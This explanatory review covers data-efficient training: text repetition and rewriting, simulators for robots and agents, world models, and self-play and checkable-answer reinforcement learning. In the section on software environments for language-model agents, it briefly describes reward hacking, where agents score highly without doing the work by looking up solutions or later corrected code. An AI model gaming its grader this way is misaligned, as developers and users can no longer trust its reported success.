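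The arrangement of the generated text also mattered. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the saving to 1.64-fold. Another variant inserted generated explanations into the original document to show how each part leads to the next, which raised the saving to 1.80-fold. Both variants showed less sign of levelling off.

The generator was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an outside model trained on other text. The savings therefore count only the 200 million tokens given to the new model, not the text used to train the generator. Kim and colleagues argue from further tests and earlier work that the gains do not come only from copying a stronger model. They expect a generator trained on the same data as the new model to work too, given enough data and compute. They chose an outside model because small models cannot follow instructions to rewrite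 text.

Generating text can also take more compute than training on it. An 8-billion-parameter generator uses about 16 billion operations to write each token, at 2 operations per parameter. A 300-million-parameter model uses about 1.8 billion to train on that token once, at 6 operations per parameter. Writing the text takes about nine times as much compute as one training pass over it, even without counting the compute for reading the original document.

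Rewriting mainly relieves a shortage of quantity, since it adds no fact or skill that neither the document nor the generator contained.

### Training first on data other than language

Models can also be pretrained on data other than ordinary text. Programs can produce unlimited amounts of structured data, such as strings that follow the rules of an invented formal language. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on such data before it trains on natural language. This is meant to teach it general skills, such as keeping track of nested structures, so that it needs less text to learn the language itself.

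*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* compares pre-pretraining with repeating the text, at equal compute. A developer could use the compute for extra passes over the text instead of pre-pretraining, so a gain over ordinary training on text alone would not show that pre-pretraining is the best use of that compute. The paper makes the comparison when text is scarce, when it is plentiful, and when a small model trains on far more text than the usual optimum. Earlier work on pre-pretraining had not explicitly made this comparison. The model size also has to be tuned separately for each method, because a fixed size could favour one of them.

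### How much a derived token is worth

Qin and colleagues put repetition and rewriting into a single formula. They keep the scaling law described above but replace the number of tokens with an effective number, D_eff:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β, where D_eff = D + ηD'

D is the number of fresh tokens and D' the number of derived ones. The factor η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. At η = 1 the two are equally useful, and at η = 0 the derived token is worthless. They found that η falls as derived text accumulates:

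η = (R*/r)·(1 − e^(−r/R*)), where r = D'/D

For repetition, r is the number of extra passes. While r is small compared with R*, η stays close to 1. As r grows, ηD' approaches R*·D, so the effective number of tokens can never exceed D·(1 + R*). R* is therefore the most that derived data can add, as a multiple of the fresh text. For repetition, the fit gives

R* = K·(D/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41), with log K = 10.93

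The logarithm has to be natural, since base 10 would put R* in the millions for the models in the study. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, the calculation is

ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42·ln 20 − 0.41·ln(6 × 10⁸) = 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.29 = 1.38

so R* is about 4.0. For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, also 20 tokens per parameter, it is about 1.5. The table adds the setting that Kim and colleagues used in 2025.

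| Parameters | Fresh tokens | R* | Effective tokens after four passes | Maximum effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 200 million | 22 | 760 million | 4.6 billion |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 37 billion | 60 billion |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 318 billion | 344 billion |

On the smallest sample, four passes are worth almost as much as four times the text, which agrees with the old rule. In the largest case, they are worth about 2.3 times the text, and further passes add almost nothing. Qin and colleagues conclude that four passes are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters at around 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should make fewer. Both the last row and this recommendation extrapolate beyond their experiments, which went up to 600 million parameters and 30 billion fresh tokens.

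In the fitted formula, R* falls as model size and tokens per parameter rise. Multiplying out the formula gives R* = K·D^(−0.42)·N^(0.01). Each doubling of the text therefore lowers R* by about a quarter. For a fixed body of text, model size hardly matters, because a larger model has fewer tokens per parameter and the two effects nearly cancel. This near-cancellation depends on the best estimates, which are considerably uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.71 to −0.15 for the exponent on model size, and from −0.55 to −0.35 for the exponent on tokens per parameter.

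Paraphrases lose their value faster than repeated text. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better than repetition in this study only for models with up to about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million. The fitted constants for paraphrasing give an R* of about 0.7 for the 600-million-parameter example and 0.03 for the 7-billion-parameter one. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, so better paraphrases might hold their value longer.

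Qin and colleagues don't count the compute used to generate paraphrases, because they say it can be done separately from training. This compute is large where paraphrasing works best. Their generator uses about 3.4 billion operations per token, about 11 times the 0.3 billion that a model with 50 million parameters needs to train on the token once. A developer can spread the generation compute over many training runs, but for a single run, leaving it out biases the comparison in favour of paraphrasing over repetition, which requires no generation.

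### Whether the savings last at larger scale

Kim and colleagues (2025) and Qin and colleagues disagree about what happens with more text. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and estimated the best possible loss of each of their three recipes at each size. They then fitted a curve of the form E + A/D^α to the results. The three recipes had similar values of α (0.23 to 0.24) and E (1.89 to 1.96).

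If two methods have the same E and α, the data saving is the same for any amount of text and equals the ratio of their A values, raised to the power 1/α. With E at 1.93 and α at 0.235, the losses of 3.75 and 3.17 at 200 million tokens give a saving of about 5.1, close to the published figure. On this basis, Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist with much larger datasets.

The prediction depends on small differences in the fitted values. When extended to 140 billion tokens, these curves differ by only about 0.12 in loss. The fitted values of E differ by up to 0.07, more than half of that gap. If E were 0.07 higher for the method with the lower loss, much of the saving at that scale would disappear, while a lower E would increase the saving. Each curve is also fitted to four points, and each point for the ensembles is itself the result of two extrapolations.

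Qin and colleagues used larger datasets but tested fewer methods. They tried repetition and paraphrasing in single models, but not ensembles or distillation. They searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at two model sizes and made only local adjustments at the others, which may have left some heavily repeated runs with too little regularization. Their formula is also imprecise. When they fitted it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, its predictions for larger models were typically off by about 8% of the loss, while the entire improvement from 3.75 to 3.17 is about 15%.

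Two other papers give evidence against the form of their law. Xu and colleagues found that limited text hurts a large model more than a small one, even with strong weight decay. A formula that simply adds a size term and a data term cannot represent this if the data term hardly depends on model size, as with repetition in the fit by Qin and colleagues. Baron and colleagues compared several formulas on their own runs and on those of Kim and colleagues, after extending each to cover ensembles. Their own formula, which includes a penalty for overfitting and a separate gain from ensembling, predicted unseen runs best. But their fit used only 25 to 400 million tokens, so it does not show what happens with billions.

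By their rule of thumb, an ensemble becomes worthwhile once the compute budget exceeds about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million tokens this is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 7,000 times the compute for a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. For 140 billion tokens, far outside the range they tested, the rule gives about 2 × 10²⁵, or 3,600 times the single-pass compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, an increase of that size takes about six years. Even if ensembles keep their full data saving at scale, developers with large datasets would not find them worthwhile until some time after text becomes scarce.

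An experiment could settle the disagreement by measuring the saving from ensembles at widely spaced amounts of text, such as 200 million, 12 billion and 140 billion tokens. Each size would require an ensemble tuned for that scale, a single tuned model that repeats the text, and models trained on larger amounts of fresh text for comparison. The ratio of parameters to tokens should stay the same throughout, so that a change in the saving reflects scale alone. If the ensemble's saving at 140 billion tokens stayed near its small-scale value, Kim and colleagues would be right. If it shrank in step with R*, the limit that Qin and colleagues found for single models would apply to ensembles too.

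For the smaller of the two new tests, training five models with 600 million parameters each for 16 passes over 12 billion tokens would take about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of Chinchilla's training compute. For the larger test, training five models with 7 billion parameters each for the same number of passes over 140 billion tokens would take about 4.7 × 10²³ operations, or about 80% of Chinchilla's training compute, plus the comparison runs and tuning. The models in both tests would still have far fewer parameters per token than the largest models in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Matching that ratio at 140 billion tokens would require models with about a trillion parameters each and more than 100 times as much compute.

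## Simulation: computing experience instead of collecting it

A simulator can produce experience that nobody has recorded, whereas repeating or rewriting text gets more use out of existing data. The developer first writes a program that imitates part of the world, or trains a model to imitate it from recordings. A second program, called a policy, then chooses actions inside the simulator, observes the results and improves, usually through reinforcement learning or by copying successful attempts. Finally, the developer moves the policy to the real robot, game or website, a step called transfer.

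Robotics shows why simulation is appealing. Reinforcement learning can need millions of attempts, and a physical robot makes them slowly and often breaks down. Simulated attempts can run in parallel on as many processors as the developer can afford. But they help only if the simulator resembles the real setting closely enough, which takes engineering, more compute or some real data.

### How a simulator's errors limit its value

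A simplified example illustrates the limit. Suppose a team wants to know how far a block slides on average after a standard push. Real pushes vary around the true average with variance v, so the average of n real pushes has an expected squared error of v/n. Simulated pushes vary just as much, but their average is wrong by b, perhaps because the simulated table is too smooth. This error is the simulator's bias. The average of m simulated pushes has an expected squared error of

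v/m + b²

More simulated pushes shrink the first term but leave b² unchanged. Unlimited simulation is therefore as accurate as n real pushes when v/n = b², which gives n = v/b². With v = 1 and b = 0.1, that is 100 real pushes. The table shows how many real pushes give the same accuracy as the simulated ones when v = 1.

| Simulated pushes | Worth in real pushes, b = 0.1 | Worth in real pushes, b = 0.05 |
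|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 385 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 400 |

At first, extra compute replaces real pushes well. But when b is 0.1, all the simulated pushes after the first 10,000 are together equivalent to at most one more real push, however many are run. Halving b quadruples the maximum number of real pushes that simulation can replace.

The team can also combine real and simulated pushes. If it knows the typical size of the bias, b, but not its direction, the best weighted average of n real pushes and unlimited simulated ones is as accurate as n + v/b² real pushes. With b at 0.1, simulation adds the equivalent of 100 real pushes, which gives a team with 10 real pushes the accuracy of 110 but is only a 1% gain for a team with 10,000. In the formula of Qin and colleagues, by contrast, the most that repeated text can add is proportional to the amount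 of fresh text.

Controlling a robot is much harder than estimating an average. Small errors in the simulator can build up over a long sequence of actions, while others, such as a wrong colour, may hardly matter. The numbers above are only an illustration, but here too, more simulated experience doesn't correct the simulator's own errors. Board games don't have this problem, because their rules are an exact simulator, so b is zero.

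### Physics simulators and domain randomization

A physics simulator uses programmed equations to compute how objects move. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one to train a policy for a five-fingered robot hand, which had to turn a block to a series of requested orientations. The simulator treated all objects as rigid and applied force directly to the finger joints, whereas the real hand's contacts are slightly soft and its fingers are moved by tendons. The team called such differences the reality gap. A policy trained in the basic simulator usually failed on the real hand before completing one rotation.

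Their main remedy was domain randomization, or training in many versions of the simulator. Across these versions, friction ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times its standard value, and the masses of the block and the parts of the hand ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times theirs. The team also varied the lighting and camera positions, delayed some actions and applied small random forces to the block. A policy trained with all these variations achieved a median of 13 consecutive rotations over ten trials on the real hand. In simulation, its median was 50, the most that a trial allowed. When the physical properties were not varied in training, the median on the real hand was 2.

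Randomization made the task much slower to learn. Without it, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours on 6,144 processor cores and 8 GPUs. With it, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours on the same hardware, to reach the same performance in simulation. The team used about 33 times as much compute with randomization and needed no practice on the real hand.

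Randomization trains the policy to cope with a range of conditions that the developer hopes will include the real ones, but it doesn't make any single version of the simulator more accurate. The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the version it was in, a form of meta-learning. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds, researchers could tell from its memory in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

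The next year, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of variations. Their training program started with a single version of the simulator and widened the range of each simulator setting as the policy learned to handle it. They trained the policy for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 cores each, and it accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

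They tested the hand on a cube that needed 26 quarter turns, the most that any cube can require. In ten trials, it completed at least half of the turns 60% of the time and all of them 20% of the time. Existing software worked out which turns to make, so the policy only had to carry them out. Sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the team used cameras instead, the success rates fell to 20% and zero.

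Good results in simulation were a poor guide to results in reality. Akkaya and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the cube's position from camera images. Without randomization, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by about 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Randomization raised the error on simulated images to 6.5° but cut the error on real ones to 7.8°.

Engineers also worked to reduce the simulator's errors directly. Akkaya and colleagues compared the movements of the real and simulated hands, added a model of some of the tendons and adjusted it to match the measurements. Engineers may have to repeat this kind of work when the robot changes. When Akkaya's team reran the 2018 policy on their updated hand, its average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0, which they attributed to changes in both the hardware and the simulator.

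Simulation has since moved from ordinary processors to GPUs. In *DeXtreme* (2022), each GPU ran 16,384 simulated copies of a robot hand at once, and training used about 42 years of experience. Faster simulation increases m, the number of simulated attempts a developer can run, but doesn't itself reduce b.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Many robot developers now train their robots on a large amount of simulated data together with a little real data, a method called co-training. The real data usually consists of demonstrations that a person records by operating the robot remotely.

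In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested how many real demonstrations simulated ones could replace. Their robot had to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. They trained policies on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations, either alone or with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, and tried several ways of weighting the two sources. The table shows the best results.

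| Real demonstrations | Successes in 20 trials, real data only | Successes in 20 trials, with simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |
| 150 | 20 | no clear change |

With simulated data added, 50 real demonstrations worked almost as well as 150 alone, so the simulated data replaced about 100 real demonstrations. Ten real demonstrations with simulated data did better than 50 without it. These comparisons are approximate because each policy had only 20 trials.

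To run many more trials, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second simulator in place of the real world. As they increased the simulated demonstrations to 4,000, the success rate rose and then levelled off. Adding demonstrations from the target setting raised the level it could reach. They also fitted a formula to the average squared error of the policy's actions:

error ∝ S^(−0.285) · T^(−0.587)

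If the number of demonstrations from the target setting (T) falls by half, the number of simulated demonstrations (S) must rise about 4.2-fold to keep the error the same. A similar formula for the policy's loss gives a 2.3-fold increase.

These formulas have the Cobb–Douglas form, in which enough simulated data can make up for any shortage of real data. But the success rates levelled off, and the error also seemed to flatten slightly at the largest values of S, so the formulas are unreliable beyond the tested range.

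For pushing tasks, a developer may gain more from modelling friction and contact accurately than from making simulated images more realistic. When the training simulator used the same physics as the target, the policy did 15.5% better than with the standard mismatch. When the simulator's images matched the target perfectly but its physics still differed, the policy did slightly worse, because the images no longer indicated which physics applied. Labelling each demonstration with its source restored the performance. Wei and colleagues expect physics to matter less when the robot grips an object firmly or when the task depends mostly on vision.

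Wei and colleagues also found that, on the real robot, the policy's actions mostly resembled the real demonstrations, even when it had been trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The policy relied on simulated data mainly in situations that the real demonstrations had not covered. The gains may have levelled off because more simulated data adds little once those situations are covered.

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports that adding simulated data to 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task raised the average success rate from 45.3% to 83.2%. The study covered six tasks on two robots, including moving objects between a counter and a cabinet and pouring a ball from a cup into a bowl.

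People did much of the work to produce that data. For each of the three kitchen tasks, they recorded 100 demonstrations in a simulated scene built to resemble the real one, twice as many as they recorded on the robot. A program then recombined these into 10,000. But simulated data made without the real tasks in mind was enough to raise the average success rate to 76.8%. Most of the gain therefore didn't require a new scene for each task, so a developer can spread the engineering work over many tasks.

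A robot can also need substantial real data even when simulated data is plentiful. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) trained a robot hand on 10,000 simulated demonstrations and varying numbers of real ones. The success rate kept rising up to about 200 real demonstrations and reached 93.3%, compared with at most 73.3% for real data alone.

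A policy that only copies demonstrations never learns from its own mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a stage in which the policy practised in the simulator through reinforcement learning. They used two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Each task had 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. The table gives the average success rate on four tasks with a real robot.

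| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| Both, followed by practice in simulation | 64.0% | 66.1% |

During practice, the policy kept training on the real demonstrations so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned from them. In a pick-and-place task with π0.5, the full method succeeded 81.3% of the time, while a version without any real demonstrations succeeded 6.3% of the time. Another simulation-only version, trained with many table and background textures, reached 10.9%. It varied only the appearance of the scene, so its poor result is weak evidence against the broader randomization that OpenAI used.

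Shi and colleagues accept that training only in simulation can work if the simulation is large and varied enough. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that large-scale simulation can let a robot handle real objects without additional training on real-world data.

More varied simulated data can help even after more of the same data has stopped helping. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), a policy learned to stack cups. Extra demonstrations in a fixed set of simulated worlds eventually stopped helping, although corrections to the policy's failed attempts brought further gains. With the total fixed at 1,000 demonstrations, increasing the number of worlds from 10 to 1,000 steadily improved results in 100 new scenes. New worlds add coverage as well as quantity, but a person or program has to build them.

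### World models learned from recordings

When the rules of a setting are unknown or too complicated to program, a developer can train a model, called a learned world model, to predict what each action will lead to. The policy can then use those predictions to plan or practise. The model replaces much of the work of writing a simulator with data and compute.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of a video game as it plays and uses the model to look ahead before each move. After two hours of play in each of 26 games, its median score was 116% of a human player's and its mean was 190%, though it beat the human in only 14 of the games. DQN, an earlier system without such a model, had a median of 96% and a mean of 220% after 500 times as much play, or about 39 days per game. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the model does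 not account for the whole reduction in play.

Dreamer systems train the policy on sequences of events that the world model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) applied an earlier version to Minecraft, where experienced players take about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond in a new, randomly generated world. Each of the trained agents found a diamond within 100 million steps of play, without learning from recordings of human play.

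Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned a world model from recorded Minecraft play, and its policy then practised inside that model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the game during training. Using a hundredth of the data, it did much better than OpenAI's earlier VPT agent. It also did better than policies that only copied recordings, which indicates that practice in the world model improved on copying alone.

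Dreamer 4's world model had 2 billion parameters, and the team trained its models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. Dreamer 4 needed only recordings, whereas the earlier Dreamer needed a very large amount of its own play. Which kind of data is easier to get depends on the setting. Play is easy to generate in a game, but a robot's practice can be slow or dangerous.

A learned world model has its own bias, and more compute can reduce it only as far as the available recordings allow. If the recordings never show what happens after a certain action, the model's prediction is a guess, and a policy that practises on it can learn the wrong response. New recordings of such cases may help more than a larger model or longer practice. The Atari and Minecraft results show that world models can greatly reduce the experience needed to learn a game, but they don't test transfer to a physical machine,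 because the games are themselves computer programs.

### Software environments for language-model agents

Language models that take actions on a computer, called agents, also practise in simulation. An agent might train in a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. In a 2026 article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe the market for these simulated environments, based on interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell them.

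An environment consists of the software and the actions the agent can take in it. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, a program or model that scores the result. In a spreadsheet environment, for example, the instruction might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the agent's table with a correct one. The agent attempts each task many times, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely.

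According to the blog post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, tests for agents typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Specialised start-ups now build environments for training, as do teams inside the AI developers and older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing. Software companies can also help build environments for their own products, since they know them best.

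Prices depend on how closely the copy matches the original. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, puts a copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. A cheaper copy may not be worth its price, because one researcher told them that many of these websites had too many bugs to be useful.

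Tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, though complex software-engineering tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each task. A task that costs $200 to $2,000 therefore makes up 8% to 45% of the combined cost of task and compute, excluding the environment. Human work is a substantial part of the total, and saving money by using a poor task can waste the larger amount spent on compute.

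SemiAnalysis notes that developers can reuse an environment for later models, which spreads its cost. The tasks stop being useful sooner than the environment does. Training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Some interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested replacing a task once the agent succeeds about 70% of the time. A more capable model therefore needs new, harder tasks.

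The grader can also be biased. An agent may get a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up the solution or finding the corrected code in a later version of a project. This is called reward hacking. More practice doesn't fix the grader and may make the agent better at exploiting it. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking. Several thought it was hard to maintain quality while producing more tasks, because someone has to manage the experts who write them and check their work.

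The evidence on how well these skills generalize is much weaker than the evidence for robots. Barber and Denain write that training on coding tasks has already shown benefits, but one founder told them mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities. These are impressions from people in the industry, some of whom sell environments, and they do not show how many real examples a simulated task can replace.

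An agent can fail at real work because the copied software differs from the original or because the work includes tasks unlike those in training. A more accurate copy would help with the first problem, but the second probably requires training on a wider range of tasks. The cup-stacking results support variety in robot training, but they may not apply to office software. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should share skills, so that practice on one helps with others.

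## Self-play: a learner that produces its own training data

The rules of a board game are enough to simulate it perfectly, but they don't show which moves are good. A learner could find out from expert games or a strong opponent, but both are scarce. Self-play uses a copy of the learner as the opponent. Recent work on language models goes beyond the contests Hwang had in mind, because a program that checks answers can replace the opponent.

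### The training loop in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, starting with random parameters and the rules of Go.

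Its model, a neural network, takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for every possible move. The second, v, predicts the winner on a scale from −1 to 1. Training repeats five steps, which run in parallel:

1. The strongest version of the network so far plays 25,000 games against itself.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It follows 1,600 lines of play from the current position, favouring moves that have led to good positions, that the network considers likely or that it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the new position at the end of each line.
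3. The program records how often the search chose each move, as a set of shares π, and who won the finished game, z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the strongest one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The fourth step reduces this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c‖θ‖²

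The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the shares from the search. The third is a form of weight decay, where θ is the set of all parameters and c sets the strength.

The loop works because search finds better moves than the network does alone. The network guesses which moves are good, and the search tests those guesses against the positions that follow. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The final network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Each round of training gives the network some of that advantage, so the next search starts from better guesses.

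Almost all the compute in this loop goes into producing data. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that makes roughly a billion searches of 1,600 positions each, or 1.6 trillion evaluated positions. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions in total. Even if training on a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating one, producing the examples took several hundred times as much compute as learning from them.

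### An opponent of equal strength

In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so the games stay close at every level of skill. This matters because a player who always loses to a champion, or always beats beginners, can't tell from the results which moves were better. When the network improves, so does its opponent, and nobody has to find a stronger one.

The match in the fifth step prevents a worse network from taking over the job of generating games. A network of equal strength would win more than 55% of 400 games only about 2% of the time. The program also adds random noise to its move probabilities. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picks moves in proportion to how often the search chose them. Without this variety, the network could play nearly the same game again and again.

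Playing an equal opponent doesn't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns to beat its current self can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Earlier research had suggested that a self-play learner might oscillate or forget old skills, but Silver and colleagues saw steady improvement in Go.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero compared

AlphaGo relied on millions of expert moves, according to a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero used none, and after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The table compares the result with earlier versions, each with five seconds per move.

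| Program | Start of training | Hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Random play | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero also used a new network design, so its lead of 1,446 Elo points over AlphaGo Lee doesn't isolate the benefit of dropping human games. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

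To isolate the effect of the data, they trained a network of the new design to predict human moves. Human games gave this network an early lead but then limited it to the level of the people it copied. The self-taught player beat it within 24 hours, although the network trained on human games remained better at predicting what professionals would play.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it used the same design and self-play method but began with human games. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The match shows that the strongest program didn't need human games, but it doesn't prove that they did harm, because Master also kept some handcrafted features from AlphaGo Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, shogi and Go.

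Human data remained useful where a learner gains too little from random play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, first imitated recorded human games and then trained against a league of versions of itself. A StarCraft player directs many units at once and sees only part of the map, so a learner that acts at random almost never finds a workable strategy. In Go, by contrast, even two random players reach a scored result within 722 moves, the limit AlphaGo Zero's developers set.

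### How search exchanges against training

A developer can make a game program stronger by training it longer or by letting it search more before each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one can replace a given amount of the other. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex suits this purpose because its rules are simple and the board can be any size.

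Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

On the 9×9 board, increasing training compute tenfold could reduce the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. A hundredfold increase would therefore reduce it by a factor of about 225. The trade-off ends when the program looks at only one position per move, since there is no search left to remove.

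On a logarithmic scale, Jones's lines of equal strength are straight. In the CES formula, this corresponds to a σ of about 1, with a weight of 0.54 on training compute and 0.46 on search compute. Training and search compute substitute for each other more easily than parameters and text do in the scaling laws for language models. But the straight lines hold only within the tested range. For any one trained network, strength levelled off as the search grew.

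Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. He suggests that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. As with over-trained language models, whether more training or more search is better depends on how much the program is used.

The exchange rate between training and search also explains how searching longer can produce better training examples. By Jones's figures, a network with 15 times the usual search plays about as well as one with ten times the training. A developer can record the moves the network chooses with the extra search, then train the network to choose them with only the usual amount. AlphaGo Zero does this in every round.

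Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). An extrapolation of their curves in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) implies that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have played better after the same training time with networks up to 100 times as large. Go and chess are much larger games, so the curves may not apply to them. A larger network also allows less search when time is limited.

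### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

A language model can use extra compute in a similar way, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or attempting a question many times. If a program can tell which attempts succeeded, the model can learn from them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The model produces its own training data, though this is not strictly self-play because it has no opponent.

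For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Each answer's reward r becomes a score relative to the group:

A = (r − mean)/standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero.

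DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

With this method, people no longer had to write out solutions, but the questions still needed known answers. The run made 1.6 passes over its questions, which implies there were about 208,000 of them. Programming problems also needed tests. The team had another model write these, then used correct programs to discard faulty tests and incorrect programs to find the tests that catch mistakes.

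The model also began with a great deal of human text. Its starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* states that this text included much mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

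Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the standard formulas. Even if every answer in the reinforcement-learning run had reached the maximum length, writing those answers and training on them would have taken about 6 × 10²² operations, or 2% as much. The large gain on AIME came from a small amount of extra compute applied to a model already trained on trillions of words.

The earlier training matters because it makes the first successes frequent enough to learn from. If a model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%, and almost all the compute used on such questions is wasted.

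### Models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the collection of questions. One language model both invents tasks and solves them. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As solver, it predicts the output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks every answer. It also runs each new program twice and rejects any that crashes or gives different results.

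The proposer's reward for a task is 1 − r̄, where r̄ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is zero if every attempt fails. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest task that the solver can still sometimes do.

Training started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and one seed program, which returned its input unchanged. The coding version's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made questions. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although all the tasks it generated involved code.

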